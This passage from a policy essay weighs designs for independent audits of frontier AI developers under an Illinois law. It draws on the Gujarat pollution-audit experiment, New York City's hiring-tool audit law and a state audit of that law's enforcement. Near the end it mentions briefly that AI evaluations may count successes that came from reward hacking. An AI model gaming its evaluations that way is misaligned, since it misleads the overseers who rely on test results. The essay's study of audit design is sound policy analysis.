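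Federal pre-emption could strengthen audits or abolish them. The draft Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large developers to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems for enforcement. If Congress replaced the Illinois audit with this system, developers would face more frequent and more thorough checks. If it only barred states from regulating frontier models, the Illinois requirement could disappear before anyone had completed an audit.

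Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 would not be enough. The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit largely leaves it out.

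This clause offers no protection against a federal law that bans state rules outright. Auditing firms therefore have to decide whether to recruit scarce specialists in 2027 for a duty that Congress might remove before it takes effect. Some will surely wait.

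## Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution audits and hiring-tool audits

Under the Illinois law, an AI developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have bought pollution audits this way since 1996, and economists have measured how truthful those audits were. New York City has required outside audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Both cases offer evidence on whether compulsory audits work.

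### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly outside audits of highly polluting factories because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and made a false report grounds for losing certification.

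Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

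With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
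| Re-checks | Very little oversight | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They came unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, so auditors gained nothing by making a plant look clean.

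### More truthful reports and less pollution

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the usual system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

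Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement can't simply be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a modest difference. Most of it was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also inflated the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

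The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits probably mattered most to these plants because the regulator penalized extreme violations far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit.

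### Which change deserves the credit

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, they can't tell how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them probably wouldn't work alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor has reason to look for a lenient one, even if a central pool pays the fee. Similarly, an auditor who is paid more but never re-checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits.

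The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors even more truthful. This is weaker evidence than the main result because all of these plants entered the bonus scheme at the same time, so some other change that year might explain the jump.

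Pollution fell because of the whole set of reforms, combined with a regulator willing to punish the worst plants. This doesn't show that paying auditors centrally alone would make anyone behave better.

The new system also failed to get more plants to file audits. About 30% of plants filed none in a given year under either system, even though the regulator could close them for not filing. Plants that don't file usually claim the rules don't apply to them, which became a much bigger problem in New York.

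### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City passed its hiring-tool law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

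The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the websites of 391 employers. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acting as job seekers spent up to 30 minutes searching each site, and the researchers checked their findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

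The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes hiring decisions. To them, a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all, which is the situation the study's title refers to. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

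Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, given that people in the audit industry said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense. A low ratio is useful evidence for someone suing over discrimination, and the suit could cost far more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. Even if every auditor was honest, the public may have seen only the flattering results. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the plant, which made bad ones harder to hide.

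### What happened when the state checked the city

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

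Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, although their firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the potential problems included auditors' independence as well as their data and methods. The department had found its 32 companies in lists of employers that had already published audits, so it was checking the ones that had made the most visible effort to comply.

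The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including stronger reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce a disclosure law, because candidates who never get a notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce the law more aggressively in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

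### Do these results apply to frontier AI?

The Illinois law avoids much of New York's problem with scope because its thresholds leave less room for judgement. Developers also couldn't legally withhold a bad report. But they have a different kind of discretion, because they write the safety frameworks that the auditors check.

The Gujarat result is harder to apply because nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent their results, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. An evaluator who depends on a developer is more likely to soften the wording of a finding or postpone an awkward question. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

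Her account is second-hand and doesn't identify the evaluators, but it is consistent with their incentives. It also suggests that access may influence evaluators as much as money does. Even an evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, needs a developer's permission to test its models again, and donations or friendships can also tie evaluators to AI companies.

Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model rigorously. These evaluators also have few potential clients, so they can't easily replace one that shuts them out. But Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors' reputations count for more in concentrated markets. An AI evaluator caught hiding a dangerous finding might never be trusted again. They add, however, that American experience shows reputation isn't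 enough without a regulator.

The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI evaluations is how repeatable the measurements are. Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree widely, for instance because only one of them counts successes that came from reward hacking. A bonus for matching a second evaluator might encourage both to use the most conventional test, even if they would learn more from a new one.

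Hiring audits, which are much simpler, already have this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Those choices can change an audit's result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, found disparities that an auditor looking only at the overall figures would have missed. Women were 51.5% of the agency's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant gap. But when the researchers examined each stage separately, they found impact ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

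Re-checks could still work for the factual parts of an AI audit. A second team could confirm when a safety committee met, count the accounts that can open a model's weights, or re-score a sample of saved test transcripts. Those checks would catch an auditor who hadn't done the work, but they wouldn't settle whether the first auditor chose the right tests.

### Comparing the remedies

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats third-party AI auditing as an ecosystem that somebody has to design. The rules adopted so far mostly restrict auditors' financial interests, as Illinois does by banning fees that depend on the result. Gujarat's experience with pollution audits suggests also changing who appoints and pays auditors.

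Rotation is the easiest change to make but probably the weakest by itself. Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, but false reports were still common because the plant also chose the next auditor. Rotation would be more disruptive in AI, where an evaluator may need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients.

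Under central payment, developers could pay a compulsory fee to a public agency, as American banks do, and the agency would pay auditors a fixed rate. The rate would have to cover the cost of a thorough audit, or auditors would again be tempted to skip work. The Gujarat experiment didn't test a compulsory fee, because it paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. Central payment wouldn't help an evaluator whose main worry is losing access to the developer's models.

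Assigning auditors would address that worry directly, provided the law also guaranteed them access. A state could choose from a list of approved auditors, such as the one California will need for its independent verification organisations. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a security risk but could not veto the choice, much as in the EU when the Commission appoints its own experts. If only two or three auditors were suitable, random assignment would make little difference, and an official would probably have to choose. That official could be biased too, so the state should publish the reasons for the choice.

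California may soon have to decide who picks AI evaluators. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. A legal requirement would give evaluators access, but if the companies still picked them, they might not pick the people most likely to find problems.

Public funding removes the need to please a paying client, but it doesn't guarantee access or good work. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but still needs developers' consent to test models before release. New York's enforcement department had no financial reason to favour employers, yet it missed most of the problems that the Comptroller found. The department said it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. Public money would probably help most if governments spent it on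 training more evaluators and on re-checks, which developers have little reason to buy.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Nobody has a similar estimate for AI. Virginia's study of auditor licensing could recommend a small trial in which the state assigns some auditors, lets developers choose others, and rechecks a sample of audits from both groups. With so few developers, the trial would produce case studies instead of reliable statistics, but the rechecks could still reveal what the first auditors had missed.
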